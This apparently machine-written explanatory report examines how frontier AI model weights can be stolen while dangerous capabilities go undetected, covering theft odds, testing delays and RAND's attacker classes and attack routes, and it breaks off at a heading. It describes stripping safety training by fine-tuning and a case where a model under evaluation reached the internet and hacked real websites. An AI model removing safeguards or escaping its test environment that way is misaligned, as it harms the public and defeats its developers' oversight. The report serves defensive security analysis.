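# Protecting frontier model weights from theft when dangerous capabilities are discovered late

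## Model weights and the time they stay exposed

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. The weights start out random, so the first output is gibberish. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. A finished model has billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and together they represent what the model has learned.

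Developers guard model weights for commercial reasons and, increasingly, for public safety. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability that exists when its developer builds it, may turn out to be good enough at biology or hacking to help someone do serious damage. Sometimes the developer learns this only after the weights exist. The security needed to stop a capable thief may then be months or years from completion, while the weights remain on the developer's servers.

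### What a copy gives the thief

Model weights are stored as ordinary files. A copy works exactly as the original does, because the model's abilities do not depend on which machine holds the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) treats the weights as the combined product of all a model's costly ingredients, which are computing, training data and refinements of method. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay.

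The developer also can't monitor or restrict how someone uses a stolen copy on private hardware. With a closed model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and customers send requests and get answers back. The developer can read the traffic, refuse some requests, cap how much one customer uses and close accounts. In September 2026 it came out that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, and CBS News notes that the company could see the misuse partly because the model ran on a system it oversaw.

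Developers normally use two kinds of safeguard against dangerous answers. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs, while safety training changes the weights themselves so that the model tends to refuse harmful requests. The filters are outside the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

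Safety training takes a little more work to remove, usually through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects some early results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's openly released Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Another group needed only about a hundred examples to remove safety training, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data weakened the safeguards. Llama 2 is now an old model, and researchers have since worked on training methods that resist tampering. Casper and colleagues still hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so such methods can only make removal more laborious. Removing safeguards is also common. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models, CBS News found more than 8,000 entries under the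 search term "abliterated", slang for a model whose refusals have been stripped out.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data offers some protection even after the weights are stolen, because it leaves less dangerous knowledge for a thief to unlock. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering significantly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and one study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. Filtering comes too late for a model already found to be dangerous, since knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

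A company that deploys its own model has a reputation and customers to lose, and it can be held legally accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a thief faces none of these constraints. It concludes that stolen closed weights would carry risks similar to those of openly released weights, potentially without any of the mitigations.

### What the thief still needs

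According to RAND, an attacker who steals a model's weights also needs computing power for inference (running the finished model) and the architecture, which specifies how many layers the model has and how the weights fit into them. Neither looks like much of an obstacle. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the text fragments that models read and write), so a million words would have cost less than seven dollars. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees need to know, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights.

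Some thieves would still struggle to get the hardware to run a stolen model. If a model has a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, the file is two terabytes. A chip with 200 gigabytes of memory holds a tenth of that, so ten such chips have to work together to run the model. Compression would reduce the number of chips but also somewhat reduce the model's quality. The thief also needs software that splits the model across the chips, and someone who can adapt that software if the architecture is unusual. A lone amateur might well fail at this, but a state or a well-funded criminal group would not. An amateur who fails can still post the file online for people with better equipment.

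Stolen weights also become outdated, because the thief doesn't get later versions of the model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best openly downloadable models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that gap held for the dangerous capability, the thief's advantage over anyone able to download and run an open model would last about that long. The gap may not hold, because the estimates concern general capability.

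A developer cannot undo the theft of its weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of risk after a release of weights as international and irreversible. The same is true of an unintended release. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

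### Other ways to take what a developer has

Other targets of theft differ from weights in what the thief can do next and whether the developer can cut off the thief's access.

Research methods are the know-how used to build a model, such as a training recipe or a way of cleaning data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stealing methods with stealing weights. Stolen weights give the thief a capability to use at once, while a stolen method helps the thief build better models over many generations, but only if the thief also has the computing power, data and engineers. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing it before publication would not have given the thief a working model immediately, but it would have given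 them an advantage in every model they trained afterwards. Methods are also harder to keep secret. Participants in the workshop behind the study thought that some of the most transformative ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, but weights, which can take up a terabyte, are too large to leak that way. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

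A single dangerous finding is smaller still. Say that testers ask a model to look for flaws in a widely used operating system, and it finds one that nobody has patched. The write-up fits in an email. A thief who takes it needs no chips and no model, only the skill to exploit the flaw, but has one weapon and no means of making more, and a patch makes it worthless. (A recipe for a pathogen has no patch, so the comparison does not always favour the defender.)

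A rival can imitate a model without breaking in to steal its weights. In distillation, as Just Security explains, a "student" model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher" model, at lower cost than training from scratch. The technique is old and often legitimate, but it becomes a security matter when a rival uses fraudulent accounts to harvest the teacher's answers on a large scale. In September 2026, MeriTalk reported, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

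It is less clear how closely the imitations match the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that even the White House, which is making the accusation, says only that the resulting models "appear to match" American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. A student model learns from the teacher's answers, so it has little chance of picking up an ability that the teacher's filters keep out of them. Distillation also requires access to the teacher. Outsiders cannot distill a model that only a company's own staff can query, and they can no longer collect answers from a public model once the company withdraws it.

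Finally, someone may use a hosted model without permission, for instance with a stolen password. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises this worry about models that run only inside a company, where testers often work with "helpful-only" variants that lack the guardrails of the public versions. An intruder who reached one of these variants could use the model's dangerous capabilities without those guardrails. The developer could still close the account, switch the model off, and perhaps see from its logs what the intruder had asked, but it could do none of this if the weights themselves were stolen.

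### The exposure window

METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, points out in its 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a developer can end most risks by ending the activity behind them. Taking a model off its public interface stops misuse through that interface, and halting internal use stops internal misuse. Stopping training, however, does not end the risk of theft. Unless security is strong, that risk begins once the model exists and lasts for as long as the developer keeps the weights.

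Not every model warrants that concern. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that openly released weights help defenders and let outsiders find vulnerabilities. The concern depends on what a particular model can do, and several developers have published policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which such a policy calls for stronger safeguards, including stronger security for the weights. A developer that sees a threshold coming can finish the security first. In a late discovery, the developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold after its weights exist but before the matching security is in place.

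An invented timeline shows the order of events.

| Date | Event | Time exposed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The weights exist | None |
| 1 May | Tests show that the model has crossed a threshold | 4 months |
| 1 January, a year on | Security becomes adequate | 12 months |

The exposure window runs from the first row to the last. It opens when dangerous weights first exist, whether or not anyone knows they are dangerous, so a thief who struck in March took the same model as one who struck in June. It may open before training ends, since developers save intermediate copies. When it closes depends on the thief, because the same weights can be safe from criminals long before they are safe from a state. RAND grades weight security from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is enough to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

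### The chance of theft

A small formula helps in thinking about the window. Let r be the theft rate, meaning the average number of successful thefts per year that a developer would suffer at its present level of security, and let E be the length of the window in years. Assume that r stays constant and that what happened last month has no bearing on this month. Now cut the window into n equal slices. The chance of a theft in any one slice is about rE/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rE/n)^n. As the slices become thinner, this approaches e^(−rE), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one theft during the window is what remains:

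1 − e^(−rE)

At an invented rate of r = 0.10, or one theft every ten years on average, the chance of theft during the timeline's one-year window (E = 1) is 1 − e^(−0.10), or 9.5%. The chance of theft by 1 May, when the test results came back, was 3.3%. A two-year window would raise the chance to 18.1%.

The chance of theft depends only on the product of r and E, so halving either one has the same effect. In the example, it lowers the chance to 4.9%. A developer can shorten the window by hardening its systems, buildings, staff access and procedures sooner. It can also lower the rate while the window is open by using interim measures, which are quick protections used until the full standard is in place.

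Nobody knows r. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with the leaks RAND mentions only if a leak need not count as a theft. The lack of documented thefts is also weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. If developers had together accumulated 30 years of exposure (another invented figure), there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no theft at a true rate of 0.10. Data on failed attempts would be more informative, but companies mostly keep it to themselves. In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to five American developers requesting data on every known attempt to access their weights, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

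The rate also changes over time. Interim measures lower it, and greater interest from thieves may raise it, for example after publicity about what a model can do. To account for this, one can replace the single product in the formula with a sum, r₁E₁ + r₂E₂ and so on, with one term for each period. If the developer in the example had halved the rate from 1 May for the rest of the year, the chance of theft over the year would have been 6.4%. The formula also simplifies by treating theft by a state that keeps the file to itself the same as theft by someone who posts it for the world to download.

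A theft may also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose the developer in the first example would notice only half of all thefts and has noticed none by the end of the year. There is still about a 5% chance that someone has stolen the weights, and strengthening security after that date would not recover any stolen copy.

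## Why dangerous capabilities are found late

In the hypothetical timeline, the weights existed for four months before anyone knew they were dangerous. Perfect, continuous testing would reduce that delay to close to zero. Actual tests are occasional and imperfect, and each weakness lengthens the time during which a thief can take dangerous weights that the developer still regards as ordinary.

### The wait for the next test

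Developers test for dangerous capabilities at intervals, so a model that crosses a threshold just after one test goes undetected until the next. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, nine of which commit to some timing for these tests. Microsoft makes an initial check at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

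Effective compute is the computing used to train a model, scaled up to account for better methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

If a model is equally likely to cross its threshold at any moment in the six months between tests, the average wait for the next test is three months. At the invented rate of one theft every ten years, there is a 2.5% chance that someone steals the weights during those three months.

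More frequent testing would reveal dangerous capabilities sooner, but good tests are slow. Anthropic (2023) wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that serious evaluations would probably require fine-tuning the model first. A reassuring result halfway through training also may not hold at the end, because later rounds of training bring out the model's abilities.

Some companies save time by comparing their model with another company's. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that is known to be below. This is sensible, but any mistake about the other company's model carries over to G42's.

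### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A test result shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. Developers call drawing out a model's capabilities elicitation, and it includes writing good prompts, giving the model tools, letting it try many times and fine-tuning it for the task. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what such a model can do. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to elicit it.

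Safety training can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may fail a biology test that it could have passed. Since a thief can cheaply remove the refusals, tests used to decide weight security need to be run on a version without them. According to METR, seven of the twelve companies commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for state-of-the-art elicitation.

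Even a conscientious team doesn't have time to try everything. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of the web, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws. Researchers at the security firm Calif had found them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, and another firm, Wiz, found them separately. OpenAI may well have known that its model was good at finding flaws in general, but the model's ability to find flaws in PHP became clear only when specialists used it on PHP.

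### Weights that become more dangerous in storage

Model weights can become more dangerous even if no one changes them. Much of what a model can do depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it run commands, look things up, check its work and try again. Better scaffolding written after a theft works just as well on the stolen copy as on the original. A thief can also fine-tune the copy with methods that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

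In 2023, Anthropic tried to allow for this by defining a dangerous model to include any model that could become dangerous through further work costing less than 1% of its training cost. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the limit would be $2 million. But the company could count only the techniques it knew of at the time, and a state might spend more than that.

When the exposure window opens therefore depends partly on what people invent later. A model that seemed harmless when it was stolen in January may turn out in June to be dangerous. This is a reason to retest old models at fixed intervals, even when nobody has trained them further. Anthropic set the interval at three months in 2023 and had lengthened it to six by 2025. It used a fixed interval because, according to its policy, it had no measure of how much later inventions add to a model's abilities.

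### Tests that models outgrow and dangers that nobody lists

A test saturates when models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish them. Safety teams then can't rely on a low score on an easy test, which used to be the quickest evidence that a model was harmless. Anthropic's 2023 policy let staff start with something like a multiple-choice test and run slower ones only if the model did well.

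In biology, quick tests are no longer enough to show that a model's risk is low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a retrospective Anthropic published in February 2026, reported that the company's models passed most of its quick, easy biology tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, because answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A new model that enters this zone has to go through the slower tests.

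By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) said that the company could not give highly specific detail about which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. In 2023, the company had set a figure for at least one danger, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to self-replication. The newer wording probably reflects the state of the science more accurately, but it leaves more room for dispute once the results are in, and the weights remain on the server during that dispute.

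Developers can also miss a danger because they are not looking for it. In METR's comparison of twelve developers' lists of dangers, Meta and G42 both list biological weapons and hacking, and Meta also lists chemical weapons, but neither lists the automation of AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list large-scale manipulation. No developer lists codebreaking separately, although it might fall under hacking. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes a surprising but impractical result in codebreaking.

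The lists also favour dangers that are easy to test for. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had concentrated on dangers that it thought likely to arise first and expected to be able to design reasonable tests for. Its July 2026 policy sets a threshold for automating research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. A danger can also lose priority. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the company's August 2026 report on its models leaves hacking out of its core threat models.

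### Results that settle nothing

The closer a model is to a capability threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A developer can clear a model that is far below the threshold in an afternoon, but for a borderline one it may need a trial in which volunteers attempt real laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind and still found the results ambiguous. It wrote in February 2026 that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The developer may have lost interest in the older model by then, but the answer still matters for the risk of theft as long as the developer keeps the old weights.

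A model can also look only slightly better on one measurement and much better on another. Anthropic's August 2026 report described an unreleased model, Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, thezvi notes, which would be about a month of progress. Someone who saw only the index would have little reason to hurry. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview, two earlier models.

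Sometimes the evidence is already in the developer's records, but nobody has looked at it. According to thezvi, the AI in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

### Why a test before release comes too late

Many safety policies have centred on testing a model before its public release. METR argued in January 2025 that this approach suits ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to customers, and an unsold car does no harm. But someone can steal a dangerous model and do harm with it before its release. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before anyone uses them.

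A developer may also release a model many months after training it, or never. Model 2 is for Anthropic's internal use only, although the company describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic did assess Model 2, but a developer that tested models only when preparing to release them would never test one like it, even though a thief may want that model most.

METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release, which helps prevent misuse by customers. It also wanted them to test earlier, at the very least before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. It said they should secure their existing weights before building anything more powerful, and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. Forecasts are the weak point in this plan. Anthropic promised in 2023 to make one before every training run, but it described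 them as information for executives and the board, with no hard commitment attached.

California's Senate Bill 53 is partly in line with METR's position. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But a quarterly summary can reach the state well after the weights it covers were created.

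### Testing early, with a margin

A developer can make up for slow and infrequent tests by setting the test threshold below the level of capability it considers dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, so that a model would reach the threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the company expected real danger. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its training.

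How long the buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln(6)/ln(g) years to grow sixfold, where ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses ninefold annual growth as an illustration of normal progress. At that pace, the buffer lasts ln(6)/ln(9) = 0.82 years, or 9.8 months. At twice that pace, effective compute would go through two years of growth in one, increasing 81-fold.

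| Growth in effective compute per year | Whole buffer | Left if the test comes three months after the alarm level | Left if the test comes a full 4x after the alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 81x | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |

The last two columns are worst cases, in which the model reaches the alarm level immediately after a test. At either pace, the calendar rule triggers the next test, because three months pass before effective compute has quadrupled. These columns leave out the time the test takes. A two-month evaluation would use up everything that remains in the lower row unless the developer paused training.

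The lower row may be plausible. METR has projected that Anthropic's AI abilities advanced about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Abilities can improve faster without effective compute growing faster, but a developer that based its buffer on the slower pace should recheck its calculations.

The buffer fails when progress jumps suddenly. Suppose a new model usually doubles effective compute, but one model makes three doublings' worth of progress at once. If its predecessor was just below the alarm level, which is a sixth of the dangerous amount, the new model is at about 8/6, or 1.33 times, the dangerous amount. The model is therefore already dangerous when a test first raises the alarm. Testing during training would catch some of these jumps, if a half-trained model shows what it can do.

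Capabilities can also jump without a large increase in compute. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% reliability per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a useless model into a useful one. A buffer measured in effective compute gives little warning of this, because nobody knows exactly how compute translates into a particular dangerous skill.

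In 2026, for example, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was large enough for the company to use it as a reference point for later models, and thezvi judges that it equaled several release cycles. This shows that it is unsafe to assume steady growth, though it doesn't prove that the step would have exceeded a 6x buffer, since release cycles don't measure effective compute. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would respond to an overshoot by immediately locking down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

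### Protecting a model before the answer is in

A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can treat the model as if it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's ASL scale is separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-3 combined filters against misuse for weapons with stronger protection against theft of the weights, mainly by non-state attackers. It was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

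The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that threshold but had improved on some of the relevant tests. After launching it, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the ASL-3 safeguards whether or not tests had shown a need for them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary and expected to need practice in getting them right. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic launched it under ASL-3 while still evaluating whether it needed those safeguards, and kept open the option of returning to weaker ones.

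The precautionary reading of a threshold reverses the burden of proof, so stronger protection is already in place during any delay in testing. Under the usual reading, a model gets ordinary protection until someone shows that it is dangerous, so each delay leaves the weights exposed for longer.

The ASL-3 safeguards were a burden, but apparently a manageable one. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. The filters sometimes blocked legitimate requests and used what Anthropic described as a moderate amount of extra computing. In a February 2026 document, Anthropic judged that it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", but warned that this might not hold for higher levels. Anthropic had some reason to understate the burden, but it also had a reason to exaggerate it, since the same document loosened its commitments.

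Whether early protection is worth its cost depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model is over the threshold, that confirming this either way takes three months, and that early protection halves an annual theft rate of 0.10. Early protection then lowers the chance that someone steals a dangerous model during those three months from 0.74% to 0.37%. If one such theft in a hundred led to a $200 billion catastrophe, the average theft would cost $2 billion, and three months of protection would be worth about $7 million. If one in ten did, it would be worth about $70 million. The developer should compare this benefit only with the cost of adding the controls three months early, because it will probably need them for its next model anyway.

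Precaution also has a political disadvantage. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But as Anthropic acknowledged, a company that says only that it cannot rule out a danger has a weak case for asking its rivals to spend money guarding against it.

The safeguards of May 2025 came with a model's launch, when its weights already existed. In November 2026 Anthropic took a precaution before training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. During the delay the new model has no weights to steal, so their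 safety does not depend on how good the company's tests are. However, the company loses time against competitors. Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he wants a law requiring all of them to assess their security before they begin training a new frontier model (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

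## How outsiders could steal model weights

During the exposure window, a developer has to block every route a thief could take to the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, has the fullest public list of these routes. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 routes that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. It found evidence that most had been used against real systems. It included a few others because specialists thought they were new but likely to work, or vouched for cases that had never become public.

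### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into numbered classes by the people, time and money behind them, which it calls operational capacity (OC). Each security level should stop attacks in the class with the same number.

| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Budget for one operation | Example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
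| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A criminal working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal group | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | A routine operation by a leading spy agency | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion | One of a leading state's few top priorities | SL5 |

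OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but start with access.

The classes describe operations, not organisations, so one spy agency can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful. A leading model's weights would probably be among a state's top hundred targets, but it is less clear whether they would be among the top handful. Their priority could change quickly if a state learned that one model had a dangerous ability no other model had.

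States also have advantages that a criminal group can't buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND assumes that OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public. The specialists largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore defines the top two levels cautiously. An SL4 system can "likely thwart" most attacks of the corresponding class, while an SL5 system could only plausibly be claimed to do so.

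### Nine categories of attack

RAND divides the 38 routes into nine categories. The most familiar is running unauthorised code, which means exploiting a software flaw to run the attacker's commands on a machine. Often the victim could have fixed the flaw. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for it had existed for more than two years. Other flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. An earlier RAND study found that a typical zero-day stayed hidden from outsiders for five years after an attacker first discovered it.

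An attacker can also log in with stolen credentials, such as passwords, keys or login tokens. In 2022, an attacker got into Uber by sending deceptive messages tailored to the target, and also used deception to get past the second login check.

A well-resourced attacker may instead undermine the access control system, which decides who gets in. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. Bypassing the system takes far fewer resources when someone has left another way in. In 2023, an access token that covered more files than intended exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's confidential data, far more than the roughly two terabytes that a model with a trillion weights takes up.

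Some routes are specific to AI. An attacker may tamper with the software that developers use to build models. Someone did this to a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit, by replacing one of its components with a malicious one. An attacker may also try to calculate the weights from a model's answers, which RAND calls model extraction. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary customer access. The specialists disagreed about how feasible it would be to extract a whole model, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Distillation is another AI-specific route.

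Another category of attack uses unusual ways to reach data and networks, including networks with no internet connection. Over 15 years, the security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that crossed into such networks on USB devices, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. Equipment also gives off sound, heat and radio signals, which attackers can sometimes use to work out what it is processing. The CIA once listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy.

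Outsiders can gain physical access with something as simple as a disguise. Thieves posing as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank fitted its computers with devices that recorded keystrokes. Outsiders can also use force, as soldiers did when they broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

In a supply chain attack, the thief goes through a company that the victim relies on. Hackers stole the financial details of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, after getting into its network through its heating and ventilation contractor. The ninth category, human intelligence, is bribing, blackmailing or planting people, and overlaps with the threat from insiders.

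### How the odds change from criminals to states

RAND asked its specialists how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route and scored the answers from 1 to 5. This selection shows the range of probabilities that each score stands for.

| Route | OC2, lone professional | OC3, criminal syndicate | OC4, state's routine operation | OC5, state's top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
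| Finding and using a zero-day | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising services or equipment the developer uses | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no internet connection | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
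| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Working out weights from a model's answers | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These figures are expert judgements, not measured success rates. RAND describes them as a rough centre of opinion, and most specialists commented on only a minority of the routes. Opinions differed more about states than about criminals. The figures are for an average technology company with SL1 defences, which a frontier developer should exceed. If a route attacks a particular defence, its figures are for a company that has that defence.

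Each figure is the chance that one step succeeds, not the chance of a complete theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real campaigns typically chain several routes. A theft that required four steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, would succeed about 24% of the time.

Having more than one possible route also raises a thief's odds of success. Suppose a thief can try two independent routes, a guarded one with a 10% chance of success and a neglected one with a 50% chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or 55%. Halving the chance of success on the guarded route lowers the total only to 52.5%, while halving it on the neglected route lowers the total to 32.5%. RAND likewise says that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

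### Where the weights sit

Developers train a large model on a cluster of thousands of chips, which hold the weights in memory throughout training. The cluster also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. The cluster's main weakness is its software. RAND judges that the standard tools for training models rely on so much outside code, or allow so much flexibility, that they are unlikely to be secure. Attackers have exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to compromise models and reach sensitive data. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read what another had left in memory, possibly including weights.

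Encryption makes stored weights useless without the key, but the key is tiny and therefore much easier to steal. For example, many specialists think it isn't feasible to leak terabytes of weights through stray radio signals or sound, but a key could leak that way. Some companies also give a few people, who may work in the legal department or in system maintenance, emergency access to all the relevant keys. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses most of the other defences and some of these people know little about security.

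Serving machines run the finished model for customers. They need the weights in usable form and have to stay online to receive requests, so the developer can't isolate them completely. Serving also creates many copies of the weights. If one copy fills ten chips and the developer serves the model on 10,000 chips, a thousand complete copies are running.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design for data centres that serve models, with strongly separated parts and one-way data links. RAND says organisations could build such a centre now with proven technology, but its fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access would make it unsuitable for many purposes. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for a mass-market chatbot.

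Many developers rent machines from cloud companies, and some let other organisations run a model on their own premises. According to RAND, modern cloud platforms give customers a range of protections that they would otherwise have to build. But the developer then also depends on the provider's security. ChaosDB, a set of flaws that researchers found in Microsoft's cloud, allowed outsiders to take over customers' accounts. In 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's suppliers and got access to 366 companies.

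Copies of the weights used for research are probably the hardest to control. Researchers fine-tune models, study their internals and compare versions, so they need freer access than a customer-service team does. They may make a copy for a short experiment and forget to delete it.

The size of model weights always offers some protection, but less than it seems. Two terabytes take 4.4 hours to send at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed it takes about 18.5 days, which gives a defender more time to notice if somebody is watching. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and then posted it on a public website to press for a ransom.

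### Copies made before anyone knew

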